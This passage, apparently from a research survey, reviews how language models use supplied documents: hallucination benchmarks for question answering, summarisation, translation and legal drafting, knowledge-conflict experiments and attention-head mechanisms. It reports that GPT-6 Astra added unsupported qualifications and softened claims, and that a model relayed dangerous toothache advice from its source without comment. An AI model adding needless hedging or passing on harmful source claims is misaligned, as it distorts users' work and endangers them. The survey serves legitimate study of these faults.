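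The score is F1, the measure that SimpleQA Verified uses, but here it counts list items and penalises both missing and wrong ones. If the reference answer has four items and a model lists three of them and nothing else, it scores 2 × 3 / (3 + 4), or 86%. If it also adds two false items, it scores 2 × 3 / (5 + 4), or 67%. A program pairs each item with the closest one in the reference answer, and a judge model decides whether the two match. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked the scores against human grades for 3,313 items and found a correlation of 0.965, so this judge is better validated than the ones for FACTS Grounding.

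| Model | F1 from memory | F1 with the page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.4 | 70.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | 37.6 |

Every model that received the page gained at least 34 points, much more than models gained from reasoning at length before answering. The ranking also changed. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open-weight model, scored below GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from memory but above both with the page. This agrees with the FACTS results, and here the questions were the same with and without the page.

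Supplying the page also removed most of the extra difficulty of complicated questions, at least for strong models. Some questions ask for details about each item, such as who received an award and whether they won. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.0 on simple lists and 22.4 on detailed ones from memory, compared with 86.0 and 82.8 with the page. Ministral 3 3B still had a gap of 15 points with the page, so a very small model can fail to combine facts even when the text supplies them.

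These scores don't measure how often a model makes unsupported claims. A model that lists fewer items may be cautious rather than wrong, and the test gives no credit for admitting ignorance. The reference answers also come from the supplied page, so a true item missing from Wikipedia's table would count as an error. This favours the model with the page, though it could hardly explain gains of 50 points.

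Small models do much better when they need to find only one fact in a short passage. *OKBench* (2025) compares answers from memory with answers based on the exact passage containing the answer. With the passage, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 91.8%, and Gemma 3 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, rose from 4.6% to 70.1%. Gemma with the passage was therefore right about four times as often as GPT-4o without it. Above three or four billion weights, larger models were only slightly more accurate than smaller ones when both had the passage.

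### Counting invented content in medical answers

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues measured unsupported content more directly in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026). They asked five models 50 questions about oral cancer, with and without passages from the German clinical guideline. A search program picked five passages for each question, and these included the reference passage 92% of the time. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with one that clinicians had drawn from the guideline. It flagged an answer if any claim contradicted the clinicians' answer or established knowledge, or contained invented specifics.

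The judge flagged 42% of answers written without the guideline and 4% of those written with it. GPT-5's rate fell from 28% to 4%. Qwen3, the worst of the five models when answering from memory, fell from 64% to 4%. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, with no search, the judge flagged none of its answers. On 25 further questions, the rate across the models fell from 32% to 1%.

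Part of the fall could come from shorter answers. Answers with the guideline averaged 264 words, against 484 without it, and a shorter answer has fewer chances to contain an error. If the error rate per word had stayed the same, the difference in length would have cut the overall rate from 42% to roughly 26%. The obvious explanation for the rest of the fall, from 26% to 4%, is access to the guideline.

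The grading is a more serious weakness. Vollmer and colleagues removed the citations so that clinicians could rate the answers without knowing which ones used the guideline, but the clinicians still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. The judge model wasn't told either, but it may have picked up the same clues. Its results also differed greatly from an earlier round of human ratings, in which clinicians found hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without the guideline, while the judge later flagged 36%. In that earlier round, clinicians also found hallucinations in 7.3% of answers from a GPT-5 assistant that had the guideline.

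Vollmer and colleagues use the judge's figures in place of those early ones. The later round of clinician ratings gives some support for that choice, since the clinicians flagged 16.5% of all the answers and the judge flagged 18.2%. But the clinicians' standards evidently shifted between rounds, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### When the document lacks the answer

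All these gains depend on a document that contains the answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) separates questions by whether the supplied text is enough to answer them. Models were right more often when the text was sufficient, but when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. They declined more often when the text was insufficient, but still gave many wrong answers.

A nearly relevant document may cause more errors than a plainly irrelevant one. *CLADE* (2026) tests small open models on questions where the supplied page names the subject, covers only the broader family it belongs to, or mentions neither. A page about a class of drugs would fall in the second group if the question were about one drug in that class. In the models with seven to eight billion weights, pages about the broader family led to far more wrong answers than pages that mentioned neither. Some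 of the difference comes from the questions themselves, because the same models also gave more wrong answers to the second group's questions when they had no page at all.

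## Summarising and translating a supplied document

Summarising and translating should be among the safest uses of a language model, because the document always contains what the model needs for these tasks, whereas it may lack the answer to a question. Most summaries and translations are largely faithful. The errors that remain are often small, such as a missing qualification or a reasonable inference that the author never made, and these are hard for both people and automatic detectors to judge.

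### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from business documents, has ranked models by the faithfulness of their summaries since 2023. By 2025 the leading models had similar, high scores, so Vectara launched a harder version that November. The new test has 7,731 articles, up from 1,000, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens. They cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. About half are simple, such as a news feature on panic attacks. The rest are complex, such as a chip manual page on the order in which a device tries its start-up modes. Vectara keeps the full set private.

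Each model receives an article and an instruction to summarise it in no more than a fifth of its length. The model must use only the information in the article, without inferring anything, and may decline if the text is unusable. HHEM, a small model trained to detect hallucinations, then scores each summary against the article from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries that contain hallucinations by this measure, excluding articles the model declined to summarise.

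Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest error rate at launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its strongest model, had a rate of 13.6% and ranked outside the top 25. Several other models that reason at length before answering, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, also had rates above 10%. Error rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones and generally rose with article length.

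The pattern continued into 2026. CodingFleet's *ai model hallucination rates 2026* reproduces the board's scores from May. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 12.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 10.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 9.8%, so the rate rose with model size among the three Claude models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at 10.4%. Anthropic and Google have released newer models since.

A very long text can be hard enough to use that a model summarises it better from memory. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compares summaries of 25 famous books that two models wrote from the full text with ones they wrote from memory. Judge models usually preferred the summaries based on the text, but for a few books, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, they often preferred those from memory. The comparison measured overall preference, not faithfulness, and the results would probably differ for a book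 that few people have written about.

### Why small models can beat frontier models

Vectara's announcement doesn't explain the ranking. One likely reason is that longer summaries have more chances to contain an unsupported claim. If 0.5% of claims were unsupported, 3.4% of summaries with 7 claims and 13.1% of summaries with 28 claims would contain at least one, a difference almost as large as the gap between the two Gemini models. Summary lengths probably don't differ fourfold, but a smaller difference could still explain part of the gap. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, which is worth comparing along with the hallucination rate.

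Stronger models may also be more willing to infer. The chip manual explains that if the first start-up mode fails, the device tries three others in turn. A summary might add that the device won't start if all four fail. This is a sensible inference that some readers would find useful, but the passage doesn't state it and Vectara's instructions forbid inference. A model that has learned to work out consequences may add such sentences more often than one that mostly copies. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that just copied the article would technically avoid hallucinations.

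The human labels in *FaithBench* give this explanation some support. Bao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and fairly weak model, wrote the largest share of summaries with no additions or errors of any kind, 38% compared with 34% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had fewer summaries with clearly unwanted content, 39% against 44%, and fell behind only when doubtful and benign additions were counted too. The evidence is weak because these gaps amount to two or three summaries per model. The effect was larger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since 21% of its summaries contained a benign addition and nothing worse.

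How a true addition got into a summary may affect whether it deserves the same penalty as a false one. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that human writers often add context deliberately, while models more often add it by fabrication. If so, counting both as hallucinations is unfair to the human writers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Pro on Google's FACTS Grounding as well as on Vectara's test, although it was one of the judges for FACTS Grounding. For someone who needs a summary with nothing added, the smaller model may be the better choice. The scores don't show that it understood the article better or picked out the more important points.

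### How well detectors agree with people

Vectara sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement ends by offering both to readers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that hallucinations are common. Outsiders can't check the detector's decisions on the articles because the articles are private. However, Vectara's researchers helped write both *FaithBench* and the paper by Tamber and colleagues, which contain some of the best evidence against the detector.

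Both works measure detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector catches and the share of faithful summaries that it passes. Random guessing gives 50%. On *FaithBench*, the best detector reached 58%, the HHEM-2.1 model 56%, and its open version 51%. *FaithBench* selected its summaries based on disagreements among detectors that included the open version, so that version should do better on ordinary text.

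Tamber and colleagues tested the open version of the HHEM detector on three other collections of human-labelled summaries and found balanced accuracies between 64% and 77%. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored between 80% and 85% with the best instructions. According to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, the leaderboard now uses a newer detector, HHEM-2.3, which may be more accurate than the ones in these tests.

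Tamber and colleagues also built a better judge, called FaithJudge. Before the judge model grades a summary, it is given other summaries of the same article in which people have marked and explained the hallucinations. The researchers tested it on *FaithBench*, which has ten summaries of each article, by giving the judge nine with their labels and having it grade the tenth. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with at most 69% for the same model without the examples.

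FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of the 203 faithful ones. It also flagged 34 of the 84 summaries whose worst fault was a benign addition, so it handled true additions fairly inconsistently. It needs people to label several summaries of each article first, which is practical for a fixed test but not for checking a new document.

False alarms distort these rates, as they do on FACTS Grounding. FaithJudge marked 13% of the faithful summaries in this difficult set as unfaithful, though the share is presumably much lower on ordinary articles. But if HHEM made this mistake on even 3% of the faithful summaries on Vectara's board, false alarms would account for nearly all of the top model's 3.3% rate.

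Rankings depend on the detector too. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, FaithJudge ranked 6 in a different order from the human labels, while Vectara's older leaderboard did so for 16. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the FaithJudge leaderboard, which also includes question answering and descriptions of data.

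Human checks suggest that models rarely invent claims outright when summarising scientific papers. For *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 model-written statements of papers' contributions against the papers themselves. They found 91.7% fully supported and the rest partly supported. A partly supported statement can still mislead, for example by making a finding sound broader than it was.

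### Scientific findings that become too general

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models for this fault. They took 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, along with 100 full medical articles, and collected 4,900 summaries. Two coders then looked in each text for three kinds of general conclusion:

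- a generic statement, which applies a result to a whole category without any number or quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, which extends what happened in a sample to the world now
- a recommendation about what people should do

A text with at least one of these counted as generalised. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 of the texts and agreed closely with the first two.

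One of the abstracts was about dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. According to the abstract, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and had no effect on their body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in this group.

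Changing "was" to "is" turns a result about the trial's participants into a general property of the drug. The model's sentence also leaves out the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it adds a claim about safety that is not in the authors' conclusion. A faithful sentence could be nearly as short: "Over 26 weeks, young people with type 2 diabetes who took dulaglutide controlled their blood sugar better than those who took a placebo."

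Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a general conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of those abstracts contained one, first after a simple request for a summary and then after a request to summarise without introducing any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
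| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries more general for every model in the table except Claude. Across the models, it nearly doubled the odds of a general conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them do so, but they did not test this. They tried only one wording and did not adjust for summary length. Asking for accuracy might lead to longer summaries, which have more sentences where a general conclusion could appear.

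It helped to lower the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the odds of a general conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, a common setting. People who use a chatbot through its website usually can't change this setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts'. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as nearly five times as likely, but a ratio of odds overstates the difference in likelihood when an event is common. In the table, the odds for ChatGPT-4o after a simple request are over seven times those for the original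 abstracts, although only 3.25 times as many texts contain a general conclusion. The experts were also writing for other experts, and a university press office might have generalised much more.

Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, and some changes they counted were slight, so the study doesn't show that most of these summaries were misleading. DeepSeek, for example, wrote that bariatric surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers where the abstract had "was associated". The difference in tense partly reflects the habits of different fields. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a general conclusion, compared with 88 of the 100 from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. A model may therefore be rewriting medical results in a style that is normal elsewhere in science. That is still a poor way to summarise a drug trial for a doctor, who may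 need to know the dose and who took part.

A follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, found that models rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, more highly than laypeople or experts did. Models may overuse generic statements because they treat them as more credible than people do, though the ratings alone can't establish this.

### Overstatement and excessive caution in newer models

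The models in that experiment are old. The closest tests of 2026 models use different tasks, and their results conflict. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined long reports that combine many sources. It used models to extract each report's main conclusions, gather evidence for and against them from the cited documents, and score how far each conclusion went beyond that evidence. On one set of research questions, 93% of the conclusions from Gemini Deep Research were materially overstated, compared with about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Combining sources that disagree is harder than summarising one document, so these rates would probably be lower for a single article.

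GPT models can also be too cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra only for a scientifically accurate paragraph, it still added about 80% as many unsupported qualifications as when they mentioned peer review.

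Asking for accuracy made ChatGPT-4o's summaries more general in 2025 and GPT-6 Astra's revisions more hesitant in 2026. The tasks are too different to show that GPT models have shifted from overstating claims to understating them. Either fault changes the original claims, however, and a user who checks only for exaggeration would miss the added hesitancy. But two doctoral students who compared GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers found that most of its retractions corrected real overstatements, while most of the added qualifications were redundant.

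### Translating scientific articles

A translation should preserve the whole text, so a translator has less freedom than someone writing a summary. Kleidermacher and Zou (*Science Across Languages*, 2025) used GPT-4o to translate scientific articles into 28 languages. Checking the results by hand would have required experts in every combination of language and subject, so they gave a model a reading test on the translations instead.

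GPT-4o read the original English article and wrote 50 multiple-choice questions about its findings, each with five answers and an "I don't know" option. The model then read the translation, with no record of having written the quiz, and answered the questions in the language of the translation. To prevent it from answering from memory, Kleidermacher and Zou used only articles on which it scored zero without any text to read. The translation's score is the percentage of questions the model gets right, so 48 out of 50 would be 96%.

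The test covered six articles, on subjects from medicine to archaeology. The translations scored about 96% on average, compared with 97.3% for the original English articles, a loss of less than one question in 50. Swedish had the highest average, 98.0%, and Tamil the lowest, 91.7%. No single translation scored below 84%. Some of the loss came from translating the quiz, since the average rose to 97.2%, almost the same as for the originals, when the questions stayed in English.

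Some of the remaining errors came from faulty questions. One asked what percentage of patients had dissociative symptoms that disappeared after treatment, and offered answers from 15% to 55%. According to the article, the symptoms improved in all the patients who had them, so none of the answers was right. The model got this question wrong in every language, including English.

High scores show that the main facts survive translation, but the quiz checks only what its 50 questions ask about. It would not reveal an invented sentence unless that sentence changed one of the answers, and it could miss a lost qualification. For example, if a translation of the fictional migraine report in the first section dropped "on average", a reader could still correctly answer that patients on the drug had three fewer attacks a month.

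The quiz is also poor at separating good translations from adequate ones. Google Translate scored 95.8% on the same articles, nearly identical to GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, translated the articles and took the test, so it might answer correctly even where its own awkward phrasing would puzzle a human reader.

Kleidermacher and Zou asked 15 scientists to read GPT-4o's translations of their own papers. Fourteen found few or no problems with how the translation conveyed the original information, but 13 complained of unnatural language or poorly handled technical terms. In French, for example, GPT-4o translated "edge coupling", a term from optics, as *couplage par bord*, where specialists would write *couplage par la tranche*. Five scientists objected that it had translated terms that people in their field normally leave in English. Two noticed that the translation of the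 same term changed from one part of the article to another, probably because the model had translated the article in pieces.

Fifteen authors are a small sample, though they were unusually well qualified to spot a change of meaning. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may handle terminology better. A more lasting problem is that people who need a translation usually can't read the original, so they can't find the one sentence whose meaning changed.

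### Legal work that must contain no material hallucination

A small error matters more in some documents than in others, but a plain hallucination rate doesn't reflect this. The *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* takes this difference into account. Artificial Analysis developed it with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The benchmark has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. In a similar public example, the model receives a set of contracts and an internal memo from a company that is about to be bought, and has to write a report on the clauses that apply when the company changes hands.

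Three judge models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division, grade each piece of work against a list of criteria. A judge gives credit only if the work meets every criterion. The work is also checked against the source documents. A single material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the score for the whole task to zero. Minor errors, which are unlikely to affect the legal interpretation, do not change the score.

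The table shows some of the results in early December 2026, with each model at its highest listed setting.

| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.7 | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
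| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Astra for Law, a version of OpenAI's model with access to a legal search index, lost nearly all its marks by missing criteria and produced only about four material hallucinations in all 120 tasks. The low scores therefore do not mean that most of the work contains hallucinations. The model met 94.4% of the criteria, but at that rate it has only about a one in five chance of meeting all of 27 independent criteria.

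Meta's Muse Spark met more of the criteria than any other model in the table, but it made far more material errors. If these errors were distributed randomly across its reports, about 81% of the reports would contain at least one. A lawyer who judged the reports by how thoroughly they covered the issues would probably prefer Muse Spark to Astra for Law, but would then have to check every page against the contracts.

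The differences between developers are larger here than on Vectara's leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.2 made about 25 times as many material errors per task as Astra for Law, and more than 12 times as many as GPT-6.2 Astra, which has no special legal index. One of the judges is an OpenAI model, but Artificial Analysis found little sign that judges favoured their own developers' work. The first version of the test had no check for hallucinations. Artificial Analysis reported that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, led that version at launch with 14.2%. The new check may have contributed to Claude's lower position, but the tasks, judges and competing models have also changed.

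## When the supplied text contradicts what the model learned

A faithful summary of an accurate article doesn't show whether the model relied on the article or its memory, because the two usually agree. To find out, researchers change a fact in a passage and then ask the model about it. A model that relies on the passage gives the altered answer instead of the original one it remembers. Researchers call this disagreement between text and memory a knowledge conflict. Early models often ignored the text, but recent ones mostly follow it. That is useful in translation, but not when the user wants the model to notice a mistake in the text.

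### How researchers alter a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, set out the method that many later experiments adapted. They start with a question whose answer is a name, date or number, and a passage that contains the answer. A program replaces every mention of the answer with another of the same type and leaves the rest of the passage alone. The model then answers the same question from the altered passage. In one of their examples, Taiwan takes the place of Germany:

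| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917 | The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917 |
| Question | Who did the US fight in World War I? | Who did the US fight in World War I? |
| Answer from the passage | Germany | Taiwan |
| Answer from memory | Germany | Germany |

Longpre and colleagues count only questions that the model answered correctly from the original passage. If pₒ is the share of altered passages for which it still gives the original answer, and pₛ the share for which it gives the substitute, the memorization ratio is

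M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

A model that answers "Germany" 15 times in 100, "Taiwan" 45 times and something else 40 times has a ratio of 15/(15 + 45), or 25%. The ratio leaves out the 40 other answers, so a low value doesn't mean the model read the passage well.

One version of T5, an early language model, was trained on questions from Google searches. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and seldom gave the substitute more than half the time. Another version, trained on questions about news articles, gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. Larger models relied on memory more. Some errors probably came from the passages, since swapping a name can leave a text that makes little sense. Human readers found the expected answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

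*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) extended the test to models that read many passages at once. Reliance on memory was still between 2% and 15% when every passage was altered, and models tended to give the original answer when only some were. *FIDES* (2026) describes altered passages as the standard test of whether a model follows retrieved evidence. Because the researchers choose the passage, a failure can't be caused by a search that found the wrong page.

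### Recent models mostly follow the text

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In the first condition, each question followed one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In the second, the model first answered from memory, and the user then said that a new source disagreed, and supplied the false sentence. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

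| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 41% |

Many of the false sentences didn't contradict anything the models knew. Without any text, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 52%. But ignorance can't fully explain the result, because GPT-5.5 also accepted false sentences that contradicted its own correct answers. In another version of the test, the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer before giving the false sentence. GPT-5.5 accepted the sentence for 98% of the questions it had answered correctly, the same rate as for those it had answered incorrectly.

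A single sentence is easy to read, and models do worse on longer passages. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted 12 questions and answers about each, and human annotators checked the drafts and had to intervene in almost half of them. The researchers then made ten versions of each article, replacing the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. They used rules to keep the passages coherent. For example, the dead and injured in an accident still added up to the total number of casualties.

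All nine models did worse on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. When it got a reasoning question wrong, it gave the real-world fact only about 2% of the time, so memory seems to have helped the models work through familiar material more than it supplied the answers. In the three models whose full results appear in the paper's main text, accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards half, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. A passage that mixes true and altered details may therefore be harder than one that is wholly invented, and is closer to a real document with a few mistakes in it.

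Both of these experiments used question answering. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to editing, turning short database entries into sentences. The entries held facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, and other versions substituted wrong or invented details. Nine open-weight models wrote the sentences in four languages, and a judge model, Kimi K3, rated how faithful they were to the entries on a scale from 1 to 5. Across 912 matched sets of entries, sentences based on false entries scored only 0.049 points lower than those based on true ones.

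Even that small difference may come from the judge, Kimi K3. It scored sentences about true entries 0.35 points higher than human raters did, and sentences about false entries 0.16 points higher. The difference between those two errors is several times larger than the effect being measured. A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the human ratings less closely and put the effect at 0.177. The models had also learned little about these subjects. The best one correctly identified entries as true, false or invented 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing, so the supplied text often conflicted only weakly with what the models had learned. The experiment is good evidence that models can put unfamiliar claims into prose without changing them, but weaker evidence about claims they would recognise as false.

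### What shifts the balance

Models follow false text less often when it contradicts a well-known fact. After giving its own answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the text's false answer for 95% of the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia but only 72% of the most-viewed. Llama 4 Maverick showed a similar drop even when it saw the false sentence without having answered first.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) looked for the same pattern in 31 open models. They gave the models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked about the capital of Poland. Larger models generally relied on memory more. Seventeen of the models also relied on memory more for countries whose names are common in ordinary text, but Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, showed no such effect. It may have learned even the obscure capitals thoroughly.

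Whether a fact changes over time or is in dispute may matter more than how famous it is. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that changing or disputed facts were the hardest to override with a supplied text, and that this distinction predicted a model's resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found instead that popularity mattered and the number of edits to a subject's database entry did not. The two results are compatible, because his questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film. If the first result holds more widely, it is a problem for users, who often supply a text because the facts have changed.

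The effect of a contradiction also depends on how plausible it is, and the direction of that effect can vary with the task. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested models with passages that agreed with a model's answer from memory, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model's answer was that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute them to the pull of Mars and an absurd one to a dance party. When GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it was right 89% of the time with an agreeing passage, 72% with an absurd one and 34% with a plausible one. When it had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. The type of passage barely affected performance when the task was to copy a sentence from it.

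GPT-5.2 did far worse at ignoring a plausible passage than GPT-5.5 did at ignoring a false sentence. The newer model may be better, but the tests also differ. Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned that the document might contain errors. Sun, Bai and Dredze took their plausible contradictions from sets of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so a model that changed its answer was not always wrong to do so.

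In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, the instruction had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the document's answer at least 91% of the time, no matter how famous the fact was. Kochelka and colleagues also told their models to treat every entry as authoritative, but scores hardly changed, probably because the models were already following the entries. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, small changes to the wording of the question changed how often a model relied on memory, by 80 percentage points or more in the most extreme case.

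Models are more likely to follow a false claim in the supplied text when additional text supports it. Replacing the bare false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to give the passage's answer. Adding unrelated text has no consistent effect. When 128 tokens of prose about plant cells separated the false sentence from the question, Pythia 2.8B, an older model, followed the text 93% of the time, up from 29%, while some newer models followed it less often, by up to 39 percentage points. Sun, Bai and Dredze found that repeating a passage increased models' reliance on it about as much as adding an explanation of why it was right.

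### Copying heads and stored associations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that build up each prediction by addition. For every token, the network keeps a long list of numbers, its internal state, and each layer adds two updates to it:

new state = old state + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens through many small units called attention heads, some of which mainly copy. One well-known kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If an answer begins "The United States declared war on", such a head can find the same words in the passage and make "Taiwan" more likely. The feed-forward update doesn't use other tokens directly. It adds associations stored in the weights, which here would favour "Germany".

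The two updates can therefore compete. As a simplified example, suppose copying gives "Taiwan" a score of 3, stored associations give "Germany" a score of 2, and no other word is possible. A model's probabilities are proportional to e raised to the score, so "Taiwan" gets 73%. If the fact were more familiar and "Germany" scored 4, the probability of "Taiwan" would fall to 27%.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for this competition in Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, as it answered from accurate documents. They measured how closely each word the model wrote resembled the parts of the document that each attention head was attending to, and how much each feed-forward layer changed the predicted next word. In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the resemblance was weaker in responses with hallucinations (claims that the document contradicted or did not support). The later feed-forward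 layers also changed the prediction more in those responses. The hallucinations seemed to occur mainly because the model lost information after the copying heads had found it, rather than because the heads missed it.

These are correlations, and the first is partly built into the measure, because an unsupported word tends to resemble the document less, whatever caused the model to write it. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, also object that nobody had checked whether the ReDeEP scores measure the use of documents and memory. They designed new scores and tested them before using them, for example by confirming that the score for document use was higher when the model had a document. They also found that hallucinations correlated with low use of the document and high use of memory.

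By contrast, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) found in *FACTUM* that when two small Llama models wrote long reports with citations, feed-forward activity was stronger when a citation was correct. Stored knowledge may help a model recognise which source backs a claim, so strong recall isn't necessarily a sign of error. This evidence is also correlational.

To test for a causal effect, Sun, Zang and colleagues added noise to the copying heads and, separately, amplified the feed-forward layers they suspected of contributing to hallucinations. Each change lowered the probability of truthful responses more than the same change to other heads or layers did. This shows that these heads and layers affect truthfulness, but not that ordinary hallucinations start in them. In a more direct test, the researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the suspect layers whenever a hallucination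 seemed likely. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

In the clearest intervention, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) gave a model images that contradicted common knowledge. Strengthening the attention heads that favoured memory and weakening those that favoured the image raised the share of answers that agreed with memory to 74%, while the opposite change cut it to 16%. Text may work similarly, but the heads may not have fixed roles. Fouilhé and colleagues cite earlier work in which heads that favoured the text and heads that favoured memory swapped roles after a slight change in the conflict.

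### Repeating the source's mistakes

A model that follows the supplied text 98% of the time also repeats the text's mistakes at that rate. In an example from Sun, Bai and Dredze, a model had to answer from a passage about treating toothache at home. The passage recommended polishing off the decay with sandpaper and putting motor oil on the tooth, and the model repeated both suggestions without comment. The answer was faithful by the definition used here, but a patient who followed it could be badly hurt.

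The judge model, GPT-4o, was supposed to check whether the answer matched the expected "yes", but it marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. Judges that rate faithfulness can therefore penalise a model for accurately reporting a false source. Over 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between two people.

### When to obey, warn or correct

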